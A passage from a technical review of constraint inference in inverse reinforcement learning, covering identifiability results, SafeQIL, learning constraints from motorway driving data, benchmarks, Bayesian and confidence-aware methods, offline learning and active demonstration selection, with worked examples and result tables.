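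Reusing the penalty unchanged can also fail when the constraint is soft. Suppose the courier has a budget of 0.5 short crossings a day and chooses partly at random, with β = 1. Her best policy takes the short bridge with probability ¼ each time, and a penalty of 4 + ln 3, or about 5.10, produces this behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that some penalty always reproduces the best constrained policy if the objective includes a suitable term, such as entropy, that makes this policy unique. Without entropy, the penalty would be 4 and every policy would be equally good.

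Suppose the river floods before half of her trips home, which raises the short bridge's advantage over the long one from 4 to 9. With the same penalty, she takes the short bridge in 98% of floods, and her expected cost rises to 0.87. If we instead treat 5.10 as the cost of a short crossing and set the budget at 2.55, we only change the units of the original constraint, which still limits her to half a short crossing a day.

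A ban can also be the wrong choice. The expert may avoid the shortcut only because it is noisy, which bothers her as much as losing 1.5 of reward. If the other route's reward fell to 3, she would take the shortcut, which is worth 8.5 to her after subtracting 1.5 for the noise. An agent that had inferred a ban would still take the other route and get 3. The recordings, made when the shortcut's reward was 10 and the other route's was 9, fit both explanations, so the choice between a ban and a penalty depends on which mistake would do more harm.

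*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a reward can encode the information in a constraint, so that a classic IRL algorithm could solve the problem. It describes choosing a reward or a constraint as a trade-off between lower complexity and better generalisation to new environments.

### What the recordings can determine

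Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of constraint inference. They assume that the constraints are known and ask which rewards could explain the expert. Their setting has finitely many states and actions and an infinite horizon with discounting. For an expert who maximises reward plus entropy under a single budget, their main theorem reduces to the following. If some policies stay strictly below the budget, the expert is optimal for exactly those rewards that have the form

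r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π_E(a|s) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] + λ c(s, a).

λ can be any nonnegative number if the expert uses the whole budget, and must be zero otherwise. The function η can be anything. It changes the reward by potential shaping, which adds η's value at the current state and subtracts its discounted value at the next state. Over an infinite episode, these terms cancel except for the value at the starting state, which the agent doesn't control.

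When the budget isn't binding, the expert's behaviour therefore determines the reward up to potential shaping, as was already known for IRL without constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a binding budget adds the last term, which makes the reward more ambiguous. In their example, an agent with β = 1 chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2, and may take the better one at most ¾ of the time. Without this limit it would take the better action 88% of the time, so under the limit it does so exactly ¾ of the time. From this behaviour, IRL without the constraint infers that the better action is worth only ln 3, or about 1.10, more than the other. IRL with the constraint can infer only that the difference is at least ln 3.

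They also show that, for a broad class of objectives including those with entropy, a learned reward is guaranteed to work under every budget and every small change in the transition probabilities only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Data from one expert cannot determine the reward this precisely when there is more than one state and the reward is unrestricted. One remedy is to allow only rewards built from a few known features, provided these features cannot reproduce potential shaping or the costs.

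Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of ignoring a constraint in IRL on a 6-by-6 grid, where the expert had to spend at most 2% of its time in each of two rectangles. They learned rewards from the expert's exact occupancy measure, then removed the limits. The table gives the loss per step compared with the best policy under the true reward, which was at most 0.5 per step. The loss also includes an entropy bonus.

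| Learner | Cells that may have a reward | Loss with the same limits | Loss with limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | 20 on the border | about 0 | about 0 |
| Knows the constraints | all 36 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Ignores them | 20 on the border | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores them | all 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

A learner that ignores the constraints must use the reward to account for the cells the expert avoids. It did this well with all 36 cells available, but the false reward remained after the constraints were gone. This is less of a problem for Hugessen and colleagues' method, which is given the true reward and keeps the penalty in a separate network that a user can remove.

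The formula can also be solved for the cost when the reward is known:

λ c(s, a) = r(s, a) − (1/β) ln π_E(a|s) − η(s) + γ E[η(s′)].

So the recordings determine at most the product λc, up to shaping. This product is the penalty that Hugessen and colleagues learn, and a separate search for λ can't extract more from the same data. For the courier who takes the short bridge a quarter of the time, the reward for the short bridge is 4 higher and the log-probabilities of her two choices differ by 1.10, so the penalty on the short bridge must be 5.10 higher. This figure depends on β, which measures how closely she optimises. If β were ten times as large, the same recordings would imply a difference of 4.11.

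If the constraint never binds, λ is zero and the recordings contain no information about the cost. A courier with two crossings a day behaves the same with a budget of 2, a budget of 3 or no budget. An investigator who sees no sign of a limit cannot conclude that none exists, because the limit might only affect the courier's behaviour on a day with a third crossing.

States that cannot be reached within T steps are a more extreme case, because no expert's recordings can contain evidence about them. This lack of evidence is easy to overlook when someone learns a cost function from short episodes and uses it in longer ones.

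We can't tell a ban from a large penalty using a finite number of recordings. If the courier never takes the short bridge in 100 crossings, we can be 95% confident that her probability of taking it is below 3%. With β = 1, the penalty must then be at least 7.5, but it could also be 20 or infinite. Recordings from tasks where the short bridge gives far more reward would either raise this lower limit or show her using the bridge, which would rule out a ban.

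### Learning the reward and the constraint together

If the reward is also unknown, the courier's long crossings could mean that the short bridge is forbidden or that she likes it less. Liu and colleagues describe several methods that infer both the reward and the constraint, but each needs an extra assumption to distinguish them.

Liu and Zhu (2022, 2023) use two nested searches. For each candidate reward, the inner search looks for a cost that penalizes the learner's best policy as much as possible while keeping the expert's cost low. The outer search picks the reward whose resulting policy makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Infinitely many pairs of reward and cost still fit, so in 2022 they assumed that both are weighted sums of known features. Under this assumption, the inner search has a single answer and the outer search converges. But that answer may not be the true one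 if the features leave out something the expert cared about.

Jang and colleagues (2023) split the reward into a task part and a remainder. A person first chooses features that describe the task, such as the pay for a crossing. The method then finds the task reward that best explains the behaviour using only these features. It treats the remainder as the negative of a cost and reuses it on other tasks. If pay is the only feature, the courier's avoidance of the short bridge ends up in the remainder. If the features also include the bridge's age, the task reward can account for the avoidance, and there may be no constraint left to transfer. The remainder is also a penalty of a particular size, so it can fail on a new task as the penalty on the shortcut did.

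Park and colleagues (2019) simplify the reward instead. Their method divides each trajectory into segments, each with its own local constraints, and assumes that the expert is rewarded only for reaching a single goal state in each segment. This makes it harder to attribute a detour to the reward, but the method would wrongly infer a constraint if the expert took a longer route for the view.

### Values that mix reward and safety

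Papadopoulos and Vouros do not try to recover a constraint at all. Their algorithm, SafeQIL (2026), uses the known reward and learns a value Q(s, a) for each state-action pair that combines future reward with a measure of safety. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability d(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The reward for each step becomes

d(s) r(s, a) + (1 − d(s)) ln d(s).

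In a familiar state, where d is close to 1, the agent receives nearly the whole task reward. In an unfamiliar state, the penalty ln d dominates. For a task reward of 1, the combined reward is 0.89 when d = 0.9, 0.15 when d = 0.5 and −1.97 when d = 0.1. An agent that strays can earn reward again by returning to familiar states.

A high task reward could still make a doubtful state attractive. With d = 0.5, a reward of 10 becomes 4.65, which is more than a reward of 4 in a perfectly familiar state. SafeQIL therefore also penalises the value of an unfamiliar state if it exceeds the value of the most similar demonstrated step. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, and so the least similar one, but the text makes clear that the most similar is meant.) A further term fits the values of the demonstrated steps to the expert's task rewards. SafeQIL trains the policy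 with SAC.

The tests used four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments with known costs that the learner does not see. In Goal, a simple robot moves between obstacles, and in Circle it must stay within boundaries. In Button and Push, a car interacts with objects. A person controlled the robots by keyboard to record 40 zero-cost demonstrations of each task.

The baselines were ICRL, a variant called VICRL that learns a probability distribution over constraints, and pure imitation with GAIL and SAC. Each entry in the table below gives the average reward and then the average cost over three training runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros tried two groups of settings for ICRL, and the table shows the group with lower costs.

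| Task | SafeQIL | ICRL | VICRL | Imitation | SAC, no constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.3 / 34 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle | 27.1 / 29 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Button | −3.8 / 70 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push | −0.6 / 57 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

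SafeQIL had lower costs than SAC alone on every task, by 30% to 92%. But VICRL was clearly better on Circle, where it earned about the same reward as SafeQIL at less than a fifth of the cost. VICRL also had lower costs on Button and Push, though it earned far less reward there. SafeQIL's rewards on those two tasks were negative, so it avoided much of the harm but failed at the tasks themselves. No method came close to the human, who earned positive rewards on all four tasks at zero cost.

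Papadopoulos and Vouros compare the methods by dividing the percentage fall in cost by the percentage fall in reward, both relative to SAC alone. Using average results, SafeQIL leads only on Goal, VICRL leads on Circle, and imitation leads on Push and, narrowly, on Button (0.68 to SafeQIL's 0.64). SafeQIL overtakes imitation on Button only when the measure also penalises variation between runs. That variation was large, with a standard deviation of 73 around SafeQIL's average cost of 70.

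They also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time on Goal. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose from 34 to 45. Without the cap on their value, the average cost fell slightly to 29, but its standard deviation rose from 3 to 14. The cap therefore seems to make training more consistent but not safer on average.

More demonstrations did not reliably improve SafeQIL's results. On Push, its cost was 57 with 40 demonstrations, 100 with 160 and 77 with 320. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's driving style changed between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. On Goal, going from 40 to 160 demonstrations doubled the reward at the same average cost, but the cost varied more between runs.

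SafeQIL avoids the ambiguity of identifying a constraint, which Papadopoulos and Vouros regard as an advantage, but its discriminator introduces another ambiguity because it measures only how familiar a state is. If every recorded walker goes round the hedge, SafeQIL penalises the path past the pond whether or not anyone has forbidden it. The learned values also include the reward of the original task, so a user with a new task has to train the agent again.

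## Recorded drivers and small data sets

In nearly all the tests so far, a trained program produced the demonstrations, and researchers could record as many as they wanted. People are harder to learn from because they don't follow a formula exactly, nobody can look up the constraint they had in mind, and there may be only a few recordings of them.

### Drivers on a motorway

Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, learned a constraint from real traffic. They used the NGSIM data set, for which overhead cameras tracked every vehicle on a stretch of the US101 motorway. Each demonstration is what one driver did over the next T seconds. Their model is a finite-horizon MDP with deterministic transitions:

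maximise Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) and g(sₜ, aₜ) = 0,

where f gives the next state, and g is 1 for a forbidden state-action pair and 0 for a permitted one. This is a hard constraint. Drivers have different goals, so each demonstration has its own reward, but all of them share the same g.

Rezaee and Yadmellat wrote the reward by hand. It favours smooth driving, a speed near the limit and a position near the current lane. They argue that such a reward is fairly easy to write, but that defining how close is too close in a given traffic situation is much harder. The state is a picture of the 16 by 64 metre area around the car, showing the lane markings and the positions and speeds of other vehicles.

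The method alternates between planning and updating the constraint, as ICRL does:

1. Train a network to compress and reconstruct the drivers' state-action pairs. It reconstructs unfamiliar pairs badly, so a large error marks a pair unlike anything the drivers did.
2. For each demonstration, generate 91 candidate trajectories from 7 lateral positions and 13 speeds. Discard those that g forbids and take the one with the highest reward.
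3. Label the driver's pairs as permitted, and label the planner's pairs as forbidden if they are unfamiliar.
4. Train g on these labels and return to step 2.

The familiarity test in step 3 prevents a problem that Peng and Billard later found in ICRL, where the expert's and the learner's data push the same state in opposite directions. But with this test, g partly measures how unusual a manoeuvre is. If the planner chooses a harmless swerve that hardly any recorded driver needed, the method will forbid it.

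The planner also has to predict the traffic. Rezaee and Yadmellat had no simulator of other drivers' reactions, so they assumed that every other vehicle would move exactly as it did in the recording. This assumption is reasonable if the plan stays close to what the driver did, but not if the car cuts in front of someone.

With the learned constraint, 0.5% of plans led to a collision and 0.3% left the road. In 1.6% of cases the planner found no permitted trajectory, and Rezaee and Yadmellat describe the constraint as rather restrictive. They scored single plans, not whole drives, and give no figures for the same planner without the constraint, so we can't tell how many collisions the constraint prevented. Collision rates are also a weak test of the constraint, since a planner that kept far more distance than the drivers did would pass just as easily.

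### A benchmark with a known answer

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody knows the exact constraints human drivers satisfy, so inferred constraints can't be checked against them. They therefore chose the constraints themselves, used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier to train an agent to obey each one, and gave the agent's recorded trajectories to the methods under test.

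In Liu and colleagues' highway task, the surrounding traffic is real, but the driver that the methods learn from is a trained agent. They took the traffic from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and cut it into 3,041 scenes of under 1,000 steps each. The agent has to stay below 40 metres per second (144 km/h) in one version of the task and keep at least 20 metres from other cars in the other.

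At 40 metres per second, a car covers 20 metres in half a second. The gaps that Gaurav and colleagues inferred from recorded traffic at that speed were more than six times that distance. A method that passes the benchmark has therefore recovered the rule its testers set, which may be quite different from the rule real drivers follow.

The benchmark's main data sets also leave out every run in which the agent broke the rule. On the highway, where traffic is unpredictable, some of those violations may have been bad luck, so the recordings make the rule look easier to keep than it is.

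For 100 test runs, the table shows the share with a violation, followed by the average reward collected before any violation. ICRL is Anwar and colleagues' method, and the adversarial and classifier baselines resemble those in their paper. VICRL is the benchmark's own method.

| Task and rule | Adversarial | Classifier | ICRL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, x ≥ −3 | 0% / 3,480 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 |
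| Ant, x ≥ −3 | 0% / 7,210 | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 |
| Walker, x ≥ −3 | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer, x ≤ 0.5 | 42% / 578 | 84% / 141 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
| Pendulum, x ≥ −0.015 | 100% / 0.9 | 58% / 5.7 | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 |
| Highway, speed | 14% / −19.3 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
| Highway, distance | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

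No method was best on every task. VICRL earned the most reward on four of the seven tasks, but it broke the speed rule in about a quarter of its drives and the distance rule in nearly a third. The adversarial baseline had the fewest violations on the highway, but its rewards show that it drove badly. An agent trained on the true constraint did better than all of these methods, so at least part of the difficulty was in inferring the constraint.

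Liu and colleagues also tried an expert that obeyed both highway rules. The learners' rewards fell considerably, while their violation rates stayed about the same. In another test they made the experts act at random some of the time, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. The learners broke the rule more often as this share rose. ICRL was the least affected, but it too did much worse at 80%.

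### Putting a number on doubt

Bayesian methods assign a probability to every possible constraint, whereas a single learned constraint doesn't show which of its parts rest on solid evidence. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) takes this approach. According to their earlier workshop paper, *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the method's advantages include learning from partial trajectories, or even separate state-action pairs, and from suboptimal demonstrators.

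In the park example, suppose we give the lawn and the pond each an independent 20% chance of being forbidden, and then see the walker take the 4-minute route round the hedge once. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each constraint set by the probability of her walk under that set, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Forbidden | Before | Probability of the walk | After |
|---|---|---|---|
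| nothing | 64% | 0.09 | 36% |
| lawn | 16% | 0.27 | 27% |
| pond | 16% | 0.12 | 12% |
| lawn and pond | 4% | 1 | 25% |

After this one walk, the probability that the lawn is forbidden is 52% and the probability that the pond is forbidden is 37%, whereas Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm would have forbidden both. After ten hedge walks, the probability that both are forbidden is above 99.99%, so the two approaches agree once there is enough evidence.

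We can list all four possible sets of constraints for two routes, but 81 cells give about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets, so Bayesian methods draw samples. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), which learns from a user's preferences between demonstrations, describes such a sampler. At each step, it picks a feature at random and proposes either switching its ban on or off or changing its penalty. It then compares how well the old and new versions explain the data, and accepts or rejects the change. In the standard form of this procedure, the sampler always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so it visits the most probable constraints most often. Papadimitriou and colleagues also have a version that works on parts of the space separately and then combines the results.

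The preference-based sampler's last step is to return the most probable constraint, which can discard useful information. In the table, the most probable single set forbids nothing, even though the lawn is more likely forbidden than not.

VICRL extends the idea to continuous states. For each state-action pair, its network returns the two parameters of a Beta distribution over the feasibility ζ, which lies between 0 and 1. Training rewards a good fit to the demonstrations and penalises distance from a prior distribution. Liu and colleagues attribute VICRL's good results to its use of a distribution over ζ, because an agent that has to satisfy every sampled constraint becomes more careful.

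### A constraint at a chosen confidence

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier methods use only the average of the distribution, although the true constraint may well be stricter. Their method lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

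They illustrate feasibility with a lane change, where ζ is the fraction of people who would judge it safe. Each parameter of a Beta distribution, minus 1, can be read as a count of evidence, the first for and the second against. If k recordings support the lane change and none count against it, ζ has a Beta(k + 1, 1) distribution, and the probability that ζ is below x is x^(k + 1). The lower bound on ζ at 90% confidence is the value it falls below with 10% probability, which is 0.1^(1/(k + 1)).

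| Supporting recordings | 0 | 4 | 19 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average feasibility | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Feasibility at 90% confidence | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

If a car may change lanes only when ζ is at least 0.8, three recordings are enough when ζ is estimated by the average. The cautious estimate requires ten, or twenty at 99% confidence. More data therefore loosen the constraint without lowering the confidence level. In the actual method, a neural network compares a new trajectory with each expert trajectory and produces fractional counts.

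This also lets the user tell whether there are enough recordings. If the cautious constraint leaves the agent with too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on the walker. At 80% confidence, rewards rose as the number of expert trajectories increased from 100 to 200 to 300, while the violation rate ended below 20% each time. With 150 trajectories, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

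At 70% confidence, the method broke the rule in fewer than 30% of runs on four of five simulated robots. It did not stay below 30% on the fifth, the pendulum, but still did better than the other methods. On the two highway tasks, it also had fewer violations and higher rewards than the other methods.

Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30% as confirmation of the 70% confidence level, but the confidence level is the probability that the constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate is the share of runs that break the true rule. A constraint that is slightly too loose might cause a violation in every run, or in none. The guarantee also depends on the network's counts being a fair measure of the evidence, which is hard to check when the true constraint is unknown.

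### How many samples a constraint needs

Yue et al. compared how much data it takes to learn a penalty, as Hugessen and colleagues do, and to learn a cost. They assume finitely many states and actions and an infinite discounted horizon. The learner samples state-action pairs to estimate both the transitions and the expert's policy. Since many answers fit any expert, they count how many samples bring the whole set of fitting answers within ε of the correct set. Ignoring logarithms and some constants, their bounds are

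|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) for a penalty and |S| |A| / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²) for a cost.

The second is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

Inferring a cost takes more samples than inferring a penalty, which only has to make the expert's actions at least as good as all others. To infer a cost, the learner must also find out which of the actions the expert never takes would have earned more reward than her own, because only those need to be forbidden. The bound grows when an unused action earns almost the same reward as the expert's, because it then takes many samples to tell which is better.

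Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a cost always needs more data. But in experiments on four small grids, the penalty did converge faster on the task it was learned from.

The ranking reversed when Yue et al. changed the environment. In the original grids, the agent moved at random 5% of the time and the goal was worth 1. In the new grids, it moved at random 10% of the time and the goals were worth 2, 7, 7 and 15. Agents trained there with the penalties entered forbidden cells, while those trained with the learned costs learned to avoid them and earned as much as the expert.

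The larger goals put penalties at a disadvantage in this test, and finding a new λ for each task, as Hugessen and colleagues suggest, would avoid this particular failure. Yue et al. also prove that a learned hard constraint keeps the agent out of any region forbidden in both environments. This guarantee does not extend to budgets above zero, though they argue that a cost is still more robust than a penalty when rewards change.

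### Learning from a fixed data set

Offline methods learn from a fixed collection of recordings, without practising in a simulator. The main earlier example is *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024). Its method needs two data sets, one from an expert and one from other policies that may have broken the constraint.

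The method takes Chou and colleagues' argument about better routes and applies it to occupancy measures, which are distributions of behaviour. Any occupancy measure with a higher reward than the expert's must include a violation. The method searches for such measures among those the recordings support, and uses them to locate the forbidden region.

Suppose the second data set contains people who cross the park by every route. A mixture of half lawn walks and half hedge walks averages 3 minutes, compared with the expert's 4, so it must contain a violation. The expert's walks show that the hedge is permitted, so the lawn must be forbidden. A mixture of lawn and pond walks also earns more than the expert, but it doesn't show which of the two is forbidden.

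### Violations that happen only in a model

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second, possibly unsafe data set with predictions from the model of the dynamics that they learn from the demonstrations. They take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, change the actions at random, and use the model to predict where the new actions lead. Each altered stretch gets a score:

reward over the 24 steps + γ²⁴ × estimated value of the final state.

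The last term matters because a few high-reward steps could lead to states that offer little further reward. Zhang and colleagues estimate this term from the reward the expert later collected from similar states. If the altered stretch scores higher than the expert's own actions do in the same model, the method treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour.

They prove that this is correct under ideal conditions. Suppose an altered stretch scored higher without any violation. The expert could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and earned more than she did, which contradicts the assumption that she was optimal. The proof needs a perfect dynamics model and the true value of the stretch's final state, which depends on how many steps remain. The learned value depends only on the state. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, this omission mainly affects the end of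 an episode.

The altered stretches show what is wrong away from the demonstrations, but not where the boundary lies. To locate the boundary, the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. If a walker could shorten her route by stepping to the left and doesn't, something on her left must be stopping her. In the KKT conditions, a multiplier λ balances the reward against the constraint, and it can be above zero only where the path touches the boundary. Zhang and colleagues apply a simplified version to each step separately because the full conditions made training unstable.

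Neither part works well alone. With only the altered stretches, the learned constraint rejected every transition in a test set of mixed behaviour. With only the KKT conditions, it was usually too permissive. For an ant with a speed limit, it accepted 99% of transitions, although only 77% were safe. The combined method accepted 68%. Over five tasks, the average gap between the share accepted and the share that was safe was 12 percentage points for the combined method, compared with 53 for the altered stretches alone and 23 for the KKT conditions alone.

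The main test used simulated robots and about 50,000 expert transitions per task. Quan and colleagues' method also received 200,000 transitions from other policies. The table gives the number of steps that broke the true constraint in a 1,000-step episode, averaged over ten runs.

| Robot | What is forbidden | Quan and colleagues | Altered stretches and KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed above 0.5 | 88 | 3 |
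| Ant | joint speeds that add up to more than 1 | 82 | 15 |
| Hopper | foot angle above 0.3 | 111 | 18 |
| Half-cheetah | position below −3 | 83 | 54 |
| Walker | forward speed above 1 | 170 | 74 |

The new method had fewer violations on all five tasks. It earned more reward on the second ant task and on the hopper, but less on the other three tasks. With the new method, the walker still broke its speed limit 7% of the time.

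The results don't yet show that a robot can learn a whole task from safe data alone. Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint from only the expert's recordings, but they trained the final policies on the other data set as well, after removing the transitions that the learned constraint rejected. They did this to match how Quan and colleagues' method is evaluated.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the altered stretches against the true constraints. Between 92% and 100% of the selected stretches contained a violation. On the half-cheetah, none broke the rule at the first step, but 83% did by the last, because reaching a wall takes time. This supports using long stretches. However, they compare these rates with the second data set, not with the stretches they discarded. The random changes to the actions were large, so some violations may come from erratic movement rather than the search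 for higher reward.

In four simulated mazes, the average overlap (IoU) between the learned and true forbidden regions was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for Quan and colleagues' method. For each method, Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden. The comparison therefore measures how well the methods rank positions, but not whether they would find the right size of region by themselves.

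If the form of the constraint is known, much less data may be enough. Zhang and colleagues used a single expert trajectory to estimate the position of a wall at −3. Their estimate was −2.98 for the half-cheetah but −2.05 for the ant, whose demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well. With the same form of constraint and more data, Quan and colleagues' method gave −1.23 for the half-cheetah and −3.99 for the ant.

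The method also requires the reward's slopes, meaning how the reward changes with small changes in state and action. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward with a learned approximation, the half-cheetah broke the constraint in 134 steps per episode. Training the approximation to match the true reward's slopes as well reduced this to 51, but those slopes wouldn't be available to someone who doesn't know the reward.

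### Choosing what to ask for

When demonstrations are hard to collect, choosing them well helps. If the walker always starts and finishes at the same gates, her hundredth walk adds little. A walk between opposite sides of the pond would show much sooner whether she may pass it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, December 2025) automates this choice.

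They represent the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best guess and an uncertainty at every point. The demonstrator takes the smoothest, shortest path that avoids the forbidden region. From the KKT conditions, the learner can work out where a path touches the boundary and which way the boundary faces there. These points are the training data. Each round then has five steps:

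1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the boundary points found so far.
2. Draw several possible constraints from it.
3. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the best path between them would probably press against the boundary at that point.
5. Ask for demonstrations between these starts and goals, and add them to the data.

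The best choice of start and goal depends on the shape of the boundary. If the forbidden region bulges outwards, they should lie on either side of the bulge, so that the path bends round it. If the boundary curves inwards, such a path might never touch it. The shape isn't known in advance, so the learner requests one demonstration of each kind.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They measured the share of sampled points that each method correctly classified as permitted or forbidden.

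| Simulated vehicle and constraint | Random choice | Active choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first shape | 97.9% | 99.96% |
| Unicycle, second shape | 99.1% | 100% |
| Unicycle, third shape | 94.9% | 99.6% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass shape | 94.2% | 99.2% |

The quadcopter's state has 12 variables, but the constraint depends only on its position in three dimensions. On this task, active choice cut the error rate from 5.8% to 0.8%. Random choice already classified most of the interior of each obstacle correctly, and the improvement came mainly near the boundaries, where a robot taking short paths will often be.

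They also ran the method on a physical seven-joint robot arm that had to move around a real obstacle. Compared with random choice, the method marked fewer permitted positions as forbidden and fewer forbidden ones as permitted. They give no accuracy figure for the arm because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

The method assumes that the learner knows the dynamics and what the demonstrator is trying to minimise. It may also request demonstrations with unsafe starts or goals. Each start or goal must be safe under the constraint drawn in step 2, but the Gaussian process only has to give it a 55% chance of being safe, or 30% for one of the four endpoints. (The printed formula has the sign reversed, but the text makes the meaning clear.) An unsafe request does no harm in a simulation, but a human demonstrator would sometimes have to refuse. A refusal would reveal something about the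 constraint, but the algorithm learns only from completed demonstrations.
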